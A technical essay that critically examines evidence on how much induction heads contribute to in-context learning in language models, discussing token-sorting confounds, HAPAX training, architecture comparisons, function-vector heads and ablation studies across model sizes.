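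This is what we would expect if induction heads caused the jump. But the score on all texts is not a simple sum of the scores on the two kinds of token, so we can't treat the difference between the two scores as induction's contribution.

### A score of 0.475 without any improvement

Suppose a model's loss is 1.5 nats on copyable tokens and 3.4 nats on the rest at every position, and only the mix of tokens changes as the text gets longer.

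| | Position 50 | Position 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on copyable tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss on other tokens | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Fraction of tokens that are copyable | 10% | 35% |
| Average loss | 3.21 | 2.735 |

The in-context learning score is 3.21 − 2.735, or 0.475 nats, although the model got no better at predicting either copyable tokens or the rest. The score would be zero if it were computed on either group alone.

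In general, the score has two parts:

score = average improvement within the groups + (rise in the copyable fraction × loss difference between the groups)

In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.25 × 1.9. With real data, the formula is exact if each average gives equal weight to the two positions. The example's numbers are invented, but the mix also changes in this direction in real text. Aoyama and colleagues found that repeated pairs become more common as the context gets longer, because there are more earlier pairs to repeat.

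Induction heads may still account for the score when it comes from a changing mix of tokens, because their copying may be why copyable tokens have a loss of only 1.5 nats. If the loss on those tokens would be 3.4 nats without the heads, the score would fall to zero and the heads would account for all of it. If the loss would instead be 2.3 nats, the score would still be 0.25 × 1.1, or 0.275, and the heads would account for only 42% of the original score. Finding the heads' share therefore requires knowing how well the model would predict copyable tokens without induction, which sorting the tokens doesn't measure.

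### Why 31.7% is not a share

The 31.7% is a fraction of tokens, not of the improvement in loss, and many of those tokens are easy to predict without induction. "Of the" occurs several times in most articles, so nearly every "the" after "of" is induction-predictable, but a model can learn that phrase from its training data. The same goes for the last piece of a long word.

An experiment in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) gives an idea of how many such tokens there are. One of the paper's 340-million-parameter models correctly predicted about half of the tokens in ordinary passages it hadn't seen before. If the passages had been exact repeats, nearly all of these tokens would have counted as induction-predictable, even though the model didn't need to copy them.

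Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, tried to exclude pairs of tokens that the model had probably memorized in training. They counted a repeated pair only if it occurred at most 1,250 times in their 10 billion tokens of training data. They call the second token of such a pair an associative-recall hit. These hits made up 6.4% of tokens in the Pile.

Lindqvist and Orvieto later counted repeated pairs with and without the frequency limit, using part of the Pile and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) used the loosest rule, counting any token that had occurred in the last 4,000 or so tokens. The table combines these results with those from Şahin and colleagues and from *Zoology*.

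| What must have occurred earlier in the text | FineWeb-Edu | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| The token | about 60% | not measured |
| The pair of tokens | 19.9–22.7% | 31.7–43.7% |
| The pair, if it is also rare in the training data | 1.7–2.4% | 3.8–6.4% |

The amount of copyable text therefore depends heavily on the rule, and also on the collection of texts and the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's counts, only about one in ten repeated pairs was rare.

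With the frequency limit, a count of rare pairs could understate how often induction is useful, because the limit excludes common pairs that copying can help predict along with the easy ones. "New York" is common in any large dataset, but so are "New Zealand" and "New Jersey". If an article has already mentioned New York, copying can still help a model choose among them.

### Tokens sorted by what came next

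A less obvious problem with the repeated-pair rule is that it sorts tokens by outcome. If "Mira Okafor" appeared earlier and "Mira" comes up again, the next word goes into the copyable group if it is "Okafor" and into the other group if it is, say, "locked". The induction heads promoted "Okafor" in both cases. The rule therefore puts the successes of exact copying in one group and its failures in the other, so the losses in the second group are not those of a model without induction.

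In the earlier example, copying lowers the loss by 3.40 nats when "Okafor" follows and raises it by 0.92 nats when "locked" follows. It therefore lowers the average loss as long as "Okafor" follows more than about 21% of the time. Neither group alone shows whether copying helps on average, because the loss in the copyable group falls by 3.40 nats however rarely the pair repeats, and the loss in the other group only rises.

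This affects the finding that the score does not jump on tokens that could not be copied. Suppose that 40% of these tokens at position 50 and 70% at position 500 follow a word that occurred earlier, and that misplaced copying adds 0.5 nats of loss each time. When induction heads form, the average loss in this group would then rise by 0.20 nats at position 50 and 0.35 nats at position 500, lowering the score by 0.15 nats. If another mechanism formed at the same time and raised the score by 0.15 nats, the two effects would cancel and no jump would be visible.

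Researchers could avoid this by grouping positions according to whether the current token had occurred before, without looking at the next one. Both cases of "Mira" would then be in the same group, and its average loss would reflect the harm as well as the benefit. By Godey and Artzi's count, though, the group would contain more than half of all positions in a long web page.

The rule also labels as non-copyable some tokens that the model may well have copied. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured an ordinary transformer's loss at the first and second mention of rare tokens in each text. In this table, the second mention came at most 511 tokens after the first.

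| Mention of a rare token | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| First | 5.79 |
| Second, after a different token | 4.03 |
| Second, after the same token as before | 1.79 |

Loss is lowest where an induction head would have an exact match. But even when the preceding token is different, loss is 1.76 nats lower than at the first mention, and more than half of all second mentions were of this kind. These differences only approximate the earlier mention's contribution, because the rows contain different tokens, which may not be equally hard to predict. Still, having seen a rare word before evidently helps a model predict it, even without a repeated pair. This could come from induction heads with looser matching or from heads that make every earlier word a little more likely. The repeated-pair rule doesn't distinguish between these and counts both as something other than copying.

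### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues also used the rule to change what a model learns. Their training method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads the whole text, but induction-predictable tokens don't count towards its training loss:

HAPAX loss = average loss over the tokens that are not induction-predictable

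The model therefore gains nothing by copying them.

The researchers had first tried to suppress induction heads more directly, by penalizing attention to the position where an induction head should look. The prefix-matching scores fell, but the model kept copying by attending to a neighbouring position. They also reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, but this left a small model with about three times as many induction heads as usual. Models seem to learn to copy as long as copying helps predict the training data.

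In the main experiment, an ordinary model and a HAPAX model started from the same random seed and trained on the same data. HAPAX training uses about a third fewer tokens, which alone might weaken a model. The experiment therefore included a control model, whose training left out the same number of tokens from each stretch of text, but chosen at random. The table compares the models after 5,000 training steps, or about 10 billion tokens. The copying test used sequences of 25 random tokens, repeated once.

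| Training method | Accuracy at copying random tokens | Validation loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Leaving out randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference to copying, so the HAPAX model copied badly because of which tokens it skipped, not how many. It also developed fewer strong induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's, which suggests that it slowly regained some ability to copy.

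The HAPAX model's in-context learning score never jumped, and it fell during training. In the two additional runs, it stayed near zero for the first 1,800 steps and then became negative. Part of this decline probably comes from the changing mix of tokens, which here lowers the score instead of raising it, so the decline is weaker evidence than it looks that the score depends on induction. Suppose a HAPAX model's loss is 6.0 nats on copyable tokens and 3.2 on the others at every position. If the copyable fraction rises from 10% to 35%, its score is 0.25 × (3.2 − 6.0), or −0.70 nats, even though the model hasn't become worse at predicting either kind of token.

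On texts where neither the token at position 50 nor the one at position 500 could be copied, the HAPAX model had lower loss than the ordinary model at both positions, but their scores did not differ significantly. The lack of a significant difference also suggests that misplaced copying did not distort the ordinary model's score much, since the HAPAX model does far less of it.

### Learning tasks without much copying

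Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks that require a new answer rather than one copied from the question, such as naming a country's capital, forming a plural or translating a word. Each prompt contained five worked examples.

In tasks with few possible answers, one of the examples often has the same answer as the question. A model that labels reviews as positive or negative can get many of them right by repeating a label it has just seen. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

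| Type of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer not in examples | HAPAX, answer not in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

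With the usual prompts, the two models had similar averages. When the answer was not in the examples, the HAPAX model did better, leading in 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was statistically significant.

But the second version probably overstates the HAPAX model's ability. On the sentiment task, its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the examples never had the right label, while the ordinary model's fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. A model that tends to avoid repeating earlier words has an advantage when the right answer is never among them, even if it understands the task no better. Word forms and translation give the fairest comparison, because the right answer is rarely in the examples even in the first version, and accuracy hardly changed between the two. The HAPAX model was somewhat better on these tasks too. For example, it formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared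 with 55.3% for the ordinary model.

HAPAX training hurt performance on tasks that require copying. When asked to pick the first of three listed words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

The main results come from one training run per method. The two additional runs, which used different hardware and numerical precision, had the same overall pattern. In those runs, both models stayed below 3% on the version without the answer in the examples until about step 3,000, then improved together. The ordinary model's in-context learning score had plateaued some time before that. The researchers also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens. The HAPAX model averaged 25.2% with the usual prompts and 30.3% without the answer in the examples, compared with 23.0% and 18.4% for the ordinary model. The HAPAX model was again worse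 at copying and had a worse in-context learning score.

The stricter version of HAPAX, which also leaves out pairs of merely similar tokens, did less well, averaging 10.9% with the usual prompts and 12.8% when the examples did not contain the answer, both below the ordinary model. But this version skips more than half of the training tokens, and no control skipped as many at random, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from weaker copying.

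The experiment is good evidence that models of this size can learn such tasks without the usual burst of induction heads. It doesn't show that they can do so without any induction, since the HAPAX models kept some. It also concerns few-shot accuracy, so we can't use it to estimate what share of the fall in loss comes from induction heads.

### Why the gap in validation loss does not price induction

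The HAPAX model had a validation loss of 3.76 nats, 1.09 more than the ordinary model's 2.67. Training on fewer tokens explains very little of this difference, because the model that skipped random tokens had a loss of 2.70. If the whole difference fell on the 31.7% of tokens that are induction-predictable, the average loss on those tokens would be about 3.4 nats higher without induction.

But HAPAX training also teaches a model not to repeat. Once "Mira Okafor" has occurred, the training loss excludes a later "Okafor" after "Mira" but includes "locked" after "Mira". The model can therefore lower its training loss by giving "Okafor" almost no probability there and dividing the rest among the other words. This table uses invented probabilities to compare such a model with one that simply can't copy.

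| Model | Probability of "Okafor" | Loss if "Okafor" follows | Probability of "locked" | Loss if "locked" follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Can't copy | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Has learned not to repeat | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

When "Okafor" follows, the last model's loss is 6.4 nats higher than the first model's. Only 3.4 nats of this come from the missing ability to copy, and the other 3.0 from the learned avoidance. The part due to avoidance has no upper limit, because a model that was perfect at the HAPAX task would give "Okafor" a probability of zero, and its loss on that token would be infinite.

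Two other results from Şahin and colleagues suggest that this avoidance is real. When the HAPAX model was given a Wikipedia passage twice, its accuracy at continuing the second copy declined during training. Six of its 10 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores also made the right token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. These heads attended to the earlier occurrence but lowered the token's probability. The gap of 1.09 nats therefore probably overstates induction's contribution, and there is no obvious way to correct it.

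A mask that leaves out every position where the current token has occurred before, whatever comes next, might give a better estimate. The model would then have no reason to learn either copying or avoidance at those positions. This mask would remove much more training data, so a control that leaves out random tokens would matter even more.

### Loss gaps between architectures

Splitting the loss by repeated pairs can also help compare transformers with other types of model, which is why Arora and colleagues introduced their rule. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some used attention and others used convolutions, which combine information from earlier positions using weights that depend on distance. So a convolution can't easily find a match that might be 10 tokens back in one text and 300 in another.

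Transformers had the lower loss overall, and the researchers calculated how much of the gap came from associative-recall hits:

share of the gap = (gap on hits × fraction of tokens that are hits) ÷ overall gap

A 158-million-parameter Hyena model had a loss of 1.61 nats on hits, compared with 0.77 for a similar transformer. Hits made up 6.4% of tokens, so this difference of 0.84 nats added 0.054 nats to the average loss. The overall gap between the two models was about 0.05 nats, so hits accounted for all of it. Across the models, hits accounted for an average of 82% of the gap, but for a simpler type of convolution they accounted for only about 40%.

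The 82% is a share of the difference between two architectures, averaged over all positions, not induction's share of in-context learning. That difference is often small. In the Hyena comparison, it is about an eighth of a typical in-context learning score. The convolution models can also use earlier text in other ways, and the comparison leaves out whatever both architectures do equally well.

A follow-up experiment in *Zoology* gives more direct evidence that transformers' advantage comes from looking up earlier tokens. The researchers added three attention layers to a convolution model with about 350 million parameters, but applied them only at positions whose token had occurred earlier in the text. The model's loss fell from 2.40 to 2.26 nats, almost matching the 2.25 of a full transformer. Attention at random positions did not help. This selection doesn't depend on the next token, so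 it avoids sorting positions by outcome. But more than half of the positions in a long text can meet the criterion, and attention there may do more than copy.

The share of the gap that comes from hits also depends on which model the transformer is compared with. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same split to Mamba, an architecture that carries a fixed-size memory through the text. At 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba's loss was about 0.12 nats higher than a transformer's on hits and 0.02 nats higher on other tokens. If hits were again 6.4% of tokens, they accounted for only about a quarter of the overall gap. Mamba is better at recall than the earlier convolution models, so recall accounts for less of its remaining disadvantage.

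Two models can have similar average losses even when one is worse at copying. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared a transformer with a purely recurrent model, both with a billion parameters, and found roughly equal average losses late in training. However, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five tokens. Its loss was lower on other tokens, especially nouns, verbs and other content words that did not continue a repeated sequence.

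The recurrent model has no attention heads and therefore no induction heads, yet its disadvantage on repeated sequences was only a fraction of a nat. Either it had learned to copy in another way or many of these tokens were easy to predict without copying. Li and Merrill treat repeated sequences as only a weak proxy for copying. These comparisons measure attention's advantage over the alternative, and that advantage may be far smaller than the benefit of copying.

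The effects of better copying may not stay within the copyable group, either. Godey and Artzi added a separate component to transformers that can point to an earlier token and copy it. The final prediction is a weighted mixture:

probability of a token = (1 − λ) × ordinary prediction + λ × copying prediction

The model learns to set λ at each position. With this component, the rest of the model relied on fewer induction heads, presumably because it had less copying to do. Loss fell both on copied tokens and on tokens where the model gave almost no weight to copying. The researchers attribute most of the overall gain to a better training signal for the rest of the model. A change in how a model copies can therefore also lower loss on tokens that could not have been copied.

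## How strong the claim is for larger models

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence in three classes of model, separately for the weak claim that induction heads produce some of the in-context learning score and the strong claim that they produce most of it.

| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the score | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
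| Most of the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The last column covers six models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. "Large" is a loose label, since the 42-million-parameter model matches the largest of the small models with MLP layers in number of layers, width and number of heads. The column contains no causal evidence, because the researchers did not ablate these models. The next table gives the researchers' ratings of each line of evidence for large models.

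| Evidence about large models | For some of the score | For most of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when the score jumps | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys change when both happen | Weak | Weak |
| Ablations | No rating | No rating |
| Single heads that also translate or match patterns | Plausibility | Plausibility |
| Knowledge of how the circuit works | Medium | No rating |
| Similarity to small models | Analogy | Analogy |

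The medium rating for the strong claim therefore depends on the evidence from timing, which is also rated medium for the weak claim. That seems generous to the strong claim, because timing alone cannot show how much of the rise in the score comes from induction heads.

### Extrapolating from small models

Olsson and colleagues also argue by extrapolation. The phase change looks much the same in all their models with more than one layer, whatever the size. If induction heads produced most of the score in small models but not in large ones, the mechanism would have to change at some size, and they see no sign of such a change in their measurements.

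The nearly constant score across model sizes supports this argument, but only weakly. If induction heads contributed 0.35 nats in a small model and only 0.15 in a large one, other mechanisms would have to grow from 0.05 to 0.25 nats to keep the total near 0.4, which would be a coincidence. But the constant score is hard to explain on any account, so it is weak grounds for ruling out another coincidence.

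None of these measurements gives the share of in-context learning that induction heads account for. A large model in which induction heads produced 40% of the in-context learning score could have the same phase change and the same total score as a small model in which they produced 90%. Some results also change with size, including how clearly induction heads stand out from other heads. Loss falls faster in large models than in small ones before the phase change, but faster in small ones afterwards. Olsson and colleagues list this reversal among their unexplained findings and advise caution about extrapolating to models many orders of magnitude larger.

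"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes the most compelling alternative explanation as other circuits that combine several heads and form at the same time as induction heads. The smallest model in the series has 32 heads and the largest has 1,600, so a large model has far more room for such circuits. Ablations in small models could not rule out this explanation, because the other circuits would hardly exist there.

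### How function-vector heads are found

Later researchers have compared induction heads with one alternative, function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt find these heads with a method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, which tests whether a head's output can lead the model to do the right task when the examples in the prompt no longer show what the task is.

1. Give the model prompts with 10 correct examples of a task, such as "Japan: Tokyo" and "Egypt: Cairo", followed by a new case, "Peru:".
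2. Record the head's output at the last token and average it over 100 such prompts.
3. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that Japan might go with Cairo. The model can no longer learn the task from them.
4. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, but replace the head's output at the last token with the average from step 2.
5. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer, "Lima".

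function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

If the probability of "Lima" rose from 0.05 to 0.08, the head's score on that prompt would be 0.03. The final score is an average over many prompts and tasks.

The average output from step 2 contains little about any single prompt, so a head can score well only if its output carries something the prompts share, such as "give the capital". The sum of the best heads' average outputs is a function vector for the task. Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to each model's internal vectors about a third of the way through its layers. This restored most of the model's usual accuracy on shuffled prompts in every model they studied except Pythia 2.8B.

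Function-vector heads form too late to be the alternative that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (2.1 billion tokens), and function-vector heads emerge at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens), long after the phase change. Function-vector heads could still contribute to the score at the end of training.

### Heads that do both jobs

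Removing induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so a 15% overlap is about three heads.

But the two scores are correlated well beyond the top 2%. In most of the models, a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score. One possible reason is that copying can raise a head's function-vector score somewhat. At the last colon of the example prompt, an induction head may copy "Tokyo" or "Cairo". Its average output over many prompts would then favour capitals in general and slightly raise the probability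 of "Lima".

This correlation matters most when researchers remove many heads. Function-vector heads tend to rank in the top 10% by induction score, so removing the top 20% also removes most of them. A drop in performance could then come from losing either induction heads or function-vector heads.

To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt spare the top 2% of function-vector heads when they remove induction heads, and remove the next heads on the induction list instead. They do the reverse when they remove function-vector heads. This isolates the heads that mainly do one job, but it probably understates the total contribution of induction, because any copying by the spared heads continues.

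### Ablations in 12 models

The 12 models were seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt removed 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy.

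When the researchers removed heads without excluding any that appeared on both lists, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. The gap between the effects of removing induction heads and function-vector heads narrowed as the researchers removed more heads, as one would expect if the two lists increasingly overlapped.

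With exclusion, most of the effect of induction heads disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing them hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two types mattered about equally in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and the gap between them widened with model size. This is strong evidence against the popular version of the claim, that induction heads are the main reason large models can learn a task from examples.

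Olsson and colleagues' claim concerns the loss at different positions, so this result is not evidence against it. Yin and Steinhardt also measured that loss, on 10,000 texts from the Pile. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, even with exclusion, though the margin shrank as models got larger.

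The score and few-shot accuracy plausibly differ because copying from the prompt contributes more to the score. Şahin and colleagues found that the score's early jump disappears on tokens that could not have been copied, whereas the answer to a few-shot question often does not appear in the prompt.

The margin between induction heads and function-vector heads can shrink even if induction heads' share of the score does not. Function-vector heads might have become more important for the score, or other heads might have compensated better for the missing induction heads. Weaker induction heads probably don't explain the smaller margin, since induction scores were similar at every model size.

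The trend also depends on only 12 models, which are quite different from each other. Llama 2 7B, the largest, had very low function-vector scores, and so did the smallest Pythia model. The highest scores were in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, whose heads are unusually wide for models of their size. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head width may affect how strong function-vector heads become. Comparing these models therefore cannot fully separate the effect of size from that of design.

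### Damage by position in models with 3 billion parameters

Kapl and colleagues ran similar ablations in October 2026 on their standard, looped and grown models of about 3 billion parameters. They also used exclusion, and recorded the rise in loss at every position up to 4,096. In agreement with Yin and Steinhardt, they found in all three models that removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing function-vector heads did, while removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot performance.

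The loss by position gives a different impression of which heads matter more. With 9% of heads removed from the looped and grown models, removing induction heads did more damage as the text went on, and eventually did more than removing function-vector heads, which did steadier damage. In the standard model, removing function-vector heads did more damage even late in the text.

These results are compatible because the score counts only the difference between late and early damage. The figures in this table are invented.

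| Heads removed | Rise in loss at position 50 | Rise in loss at position 500 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Function-vector heads | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

In this example, the function-vector heads matter more at position 500 than the induction heads do, but removing them hardly changes the score because they matter almost as much at position 50. If the intact model's score were 0.40 nats, the induction heads would account for 20% of it and the function-vector heads for 2.5%. So even if induction heads produced most of the score in a large model, other heads could contribute more to its predictions late in a text.

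It is less clear what function-vector heads do in ordinary text, which rarely contains a list of worked examples. Removing them raises the loss almost from the start of the text, so they presumably do something useful even with very little context.

Kapl and colleagues also found that removing larger fractions of the induction heads lowered the score more in the looped and grown models than in the standard one, although all three had trained on the same text in the same order. How a model is built and trained can apparently change how much it relies on induction heads, so these heads may not account for the same share of in-context learning in all models of a given size. But each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

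### Task results in models with up to 66 billion parameters

Several studies of other models find that removing induction heads greatly reduces performance on tasks, but they don't measure the loss at different positions.

Crosbie and Shutova removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and from InternLM2-20B, which has 20 billion parameters and 2,304 heads. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two tasks. The first is to recognize letter sequences such as "X H X H", with 10 examples in the prompt. The second is to sort pairs of words into four types, with 20 examples. The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads.

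| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing would give about 50% on the letters and 25% on the word pairs, so removing 3% of Llama's heads left its accuracy on the letters close to chance. The larger model lost less accuracy on most of the study's tasks, but this is weak evidence of a trend with size because the comparison covers only two models, from different developers.

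Removing induction heads also made examples less useful in more realistic tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with 10 examples minus accuracy with none. In a task that involved telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads from Llama-3-8B cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% when random heads were removed.

These ablations did not exclude function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt's objection applies. Crosbie and Shutova also blocked the induction pattern inside the selected heads without removing them. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on the letters to 61.2%, further than removing the heads did. This does not settle the objection, because the blocked positions included the labels of earlier examples, and function-vector heads also attend to the examples' answers.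 A head that carried a summary of the task could therefore have lost its input. Repeating the experiment without the top function-vector heads would be more informative. Crosbie and Shutova note that removing one mechanism cannot show that it is the only one.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an even more concentrated effect in Llama-3.1-8B. With 10 examples in the prompt, removing the top induction head barely affected the model's ability to recognize a pattern, but removing more than three of its 1,024 heads effectively disabled that ability.

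The largest model in this literature is OPT-66B. Crosbie and Shutova describe a study in which Bansal and colleagues (2023) removed up to 70% of its attention heads with little loss of performance on a range of tasks. Much the same heads were important across tasks and numbers of examples, and some of them had high prefix-matching scores. This partial overlap is compatible with an important role for induction heads, but Bansal and colleagues chose heads by their importance for the tasks and did not directly test the effect of removing induction heads. We can also learn little about the remaining heads from those that could be removed safely.

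### Sequences that only the context can predict

Other experiments use artificial sequences, in which a model cannot rely on what it learned in training. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They arranged a few random tokens into chunks, each with a different fixed order, and repeated the chunks in a random sequence. If the chunks are "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", then c is sometimes followed by a and sometimes by b. A head that copies whatever followed an earlier c will often be wrong, so the model also has to work out which chunk it is in.

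The researchers replaced the outputs of all the induction heads with zeros. The two smaller models then performed at chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

This experiment supports the broader idea of induction that the strong claim relies on. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the token from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers attended to all possible continuations. When the researchers removed a previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still mostly attended to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost entirely stopped selecting those from the right chunk. In a sentence about San Antonio and San Francisco where the next word after "San" should be "Antonio", the more flexible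 of two heads favoured "Antonio", while the simpler one attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco".

The near-total collapse in the smaller models occurred on artificial sequences, so it is not a measure of how much induction contributes to in-context learning in ordinary text, where a model can predict many tokens without copying.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* tested four slightly larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It gave each model a list of 500 random words, repeated one from the middle, and measured the probability the model assigned to the word that had followed it in the list. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, that probability was 4.3% with one induction head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.42% to 0.02%. Removing random heads instead often raised the probability.

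Llama-3.1-8B assigned the word a probability below 0.1% whether the researchers removed one induction head or 100. A single repeated word in a random list is evidently a weak cue for these models, even though all of them have heads that can find it. The ranking of heads is also somewhat uncertain. The average head in this model had an induction score of 0.31, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads reached 0.3 in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

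The distinction between induction heads and function-vector heads may be too sharp. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the model has to continue the pattern. In Gemma-2 9B, removing the previous-token heads made the model return almost completely to ordinary addition. The model seems to use a circuit like the one behind induction, but to carry forward an operation, "add one", instead of a token. A head that does this would be an induction head in the broad sense that Olsson and colleagues had in mind, and it would also do what function-vector heads do. How much of in-context learning in large models counts as induction depends partly on whether such heads are classed as induction heads.

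### No loss-based ablation above 7 billion parameters

Llama 2 7B is the largest model with a known result on the in-context learning score. No one appears to have published an experiment that involved removing the induction heads from a larger model, including any frontier model, and measuring how the score changed. AI companies may have run such experiments without publishing the results.

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) locates induction heads in Falcon 40B and Llama 3 70B, but their presence does not show how much they contribute to in-context learning.

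Computing power is no longer a good reason for the gap. Olsson and colleagues would have needed to remove every head in turn, but a researcher with a list of induction heads can remove them together. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. One GPU performing 400 trillion operations per second could do that in half an hour, although the model would have to be spread over several GPUs to fit in memory. Twenty runs, enough for several cutoffs and some random comparisons, would take about 10 GPU-hours. The experiment requires access to the model's weights, so for most frontier models only the developer could do it.

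Choosing which heads to remove would be harder than running the model. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares induction scores in two families of models. In Pythia, high-scoring heads are scattered over many layers, and their number grows with model size. Qwen2.5 has fewer, concentrated in the middle and later layers. Qwen2.5 and the Llama 3 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. None of the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt studied uses it. An induction-score cutoff that suits Pythia might therefore remove too many or too few heads from a newer model.

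Wang found a way to suppress induction without choosing a list of heads. The method uses a model's weights to identify two directions in the vectors that pass between layers, out of 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. Deleting them removed 82–96% of induction ability in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Comparing the in-context learning score before and after the deletion would give an estimate that includes induction by heads below any cutoff. Other parts of the model may use the same two directions, so the deletion could damage more than induction. To check for this, the estimate would need to be compared with the effect of deleting other pairs of directions that carry as much information.
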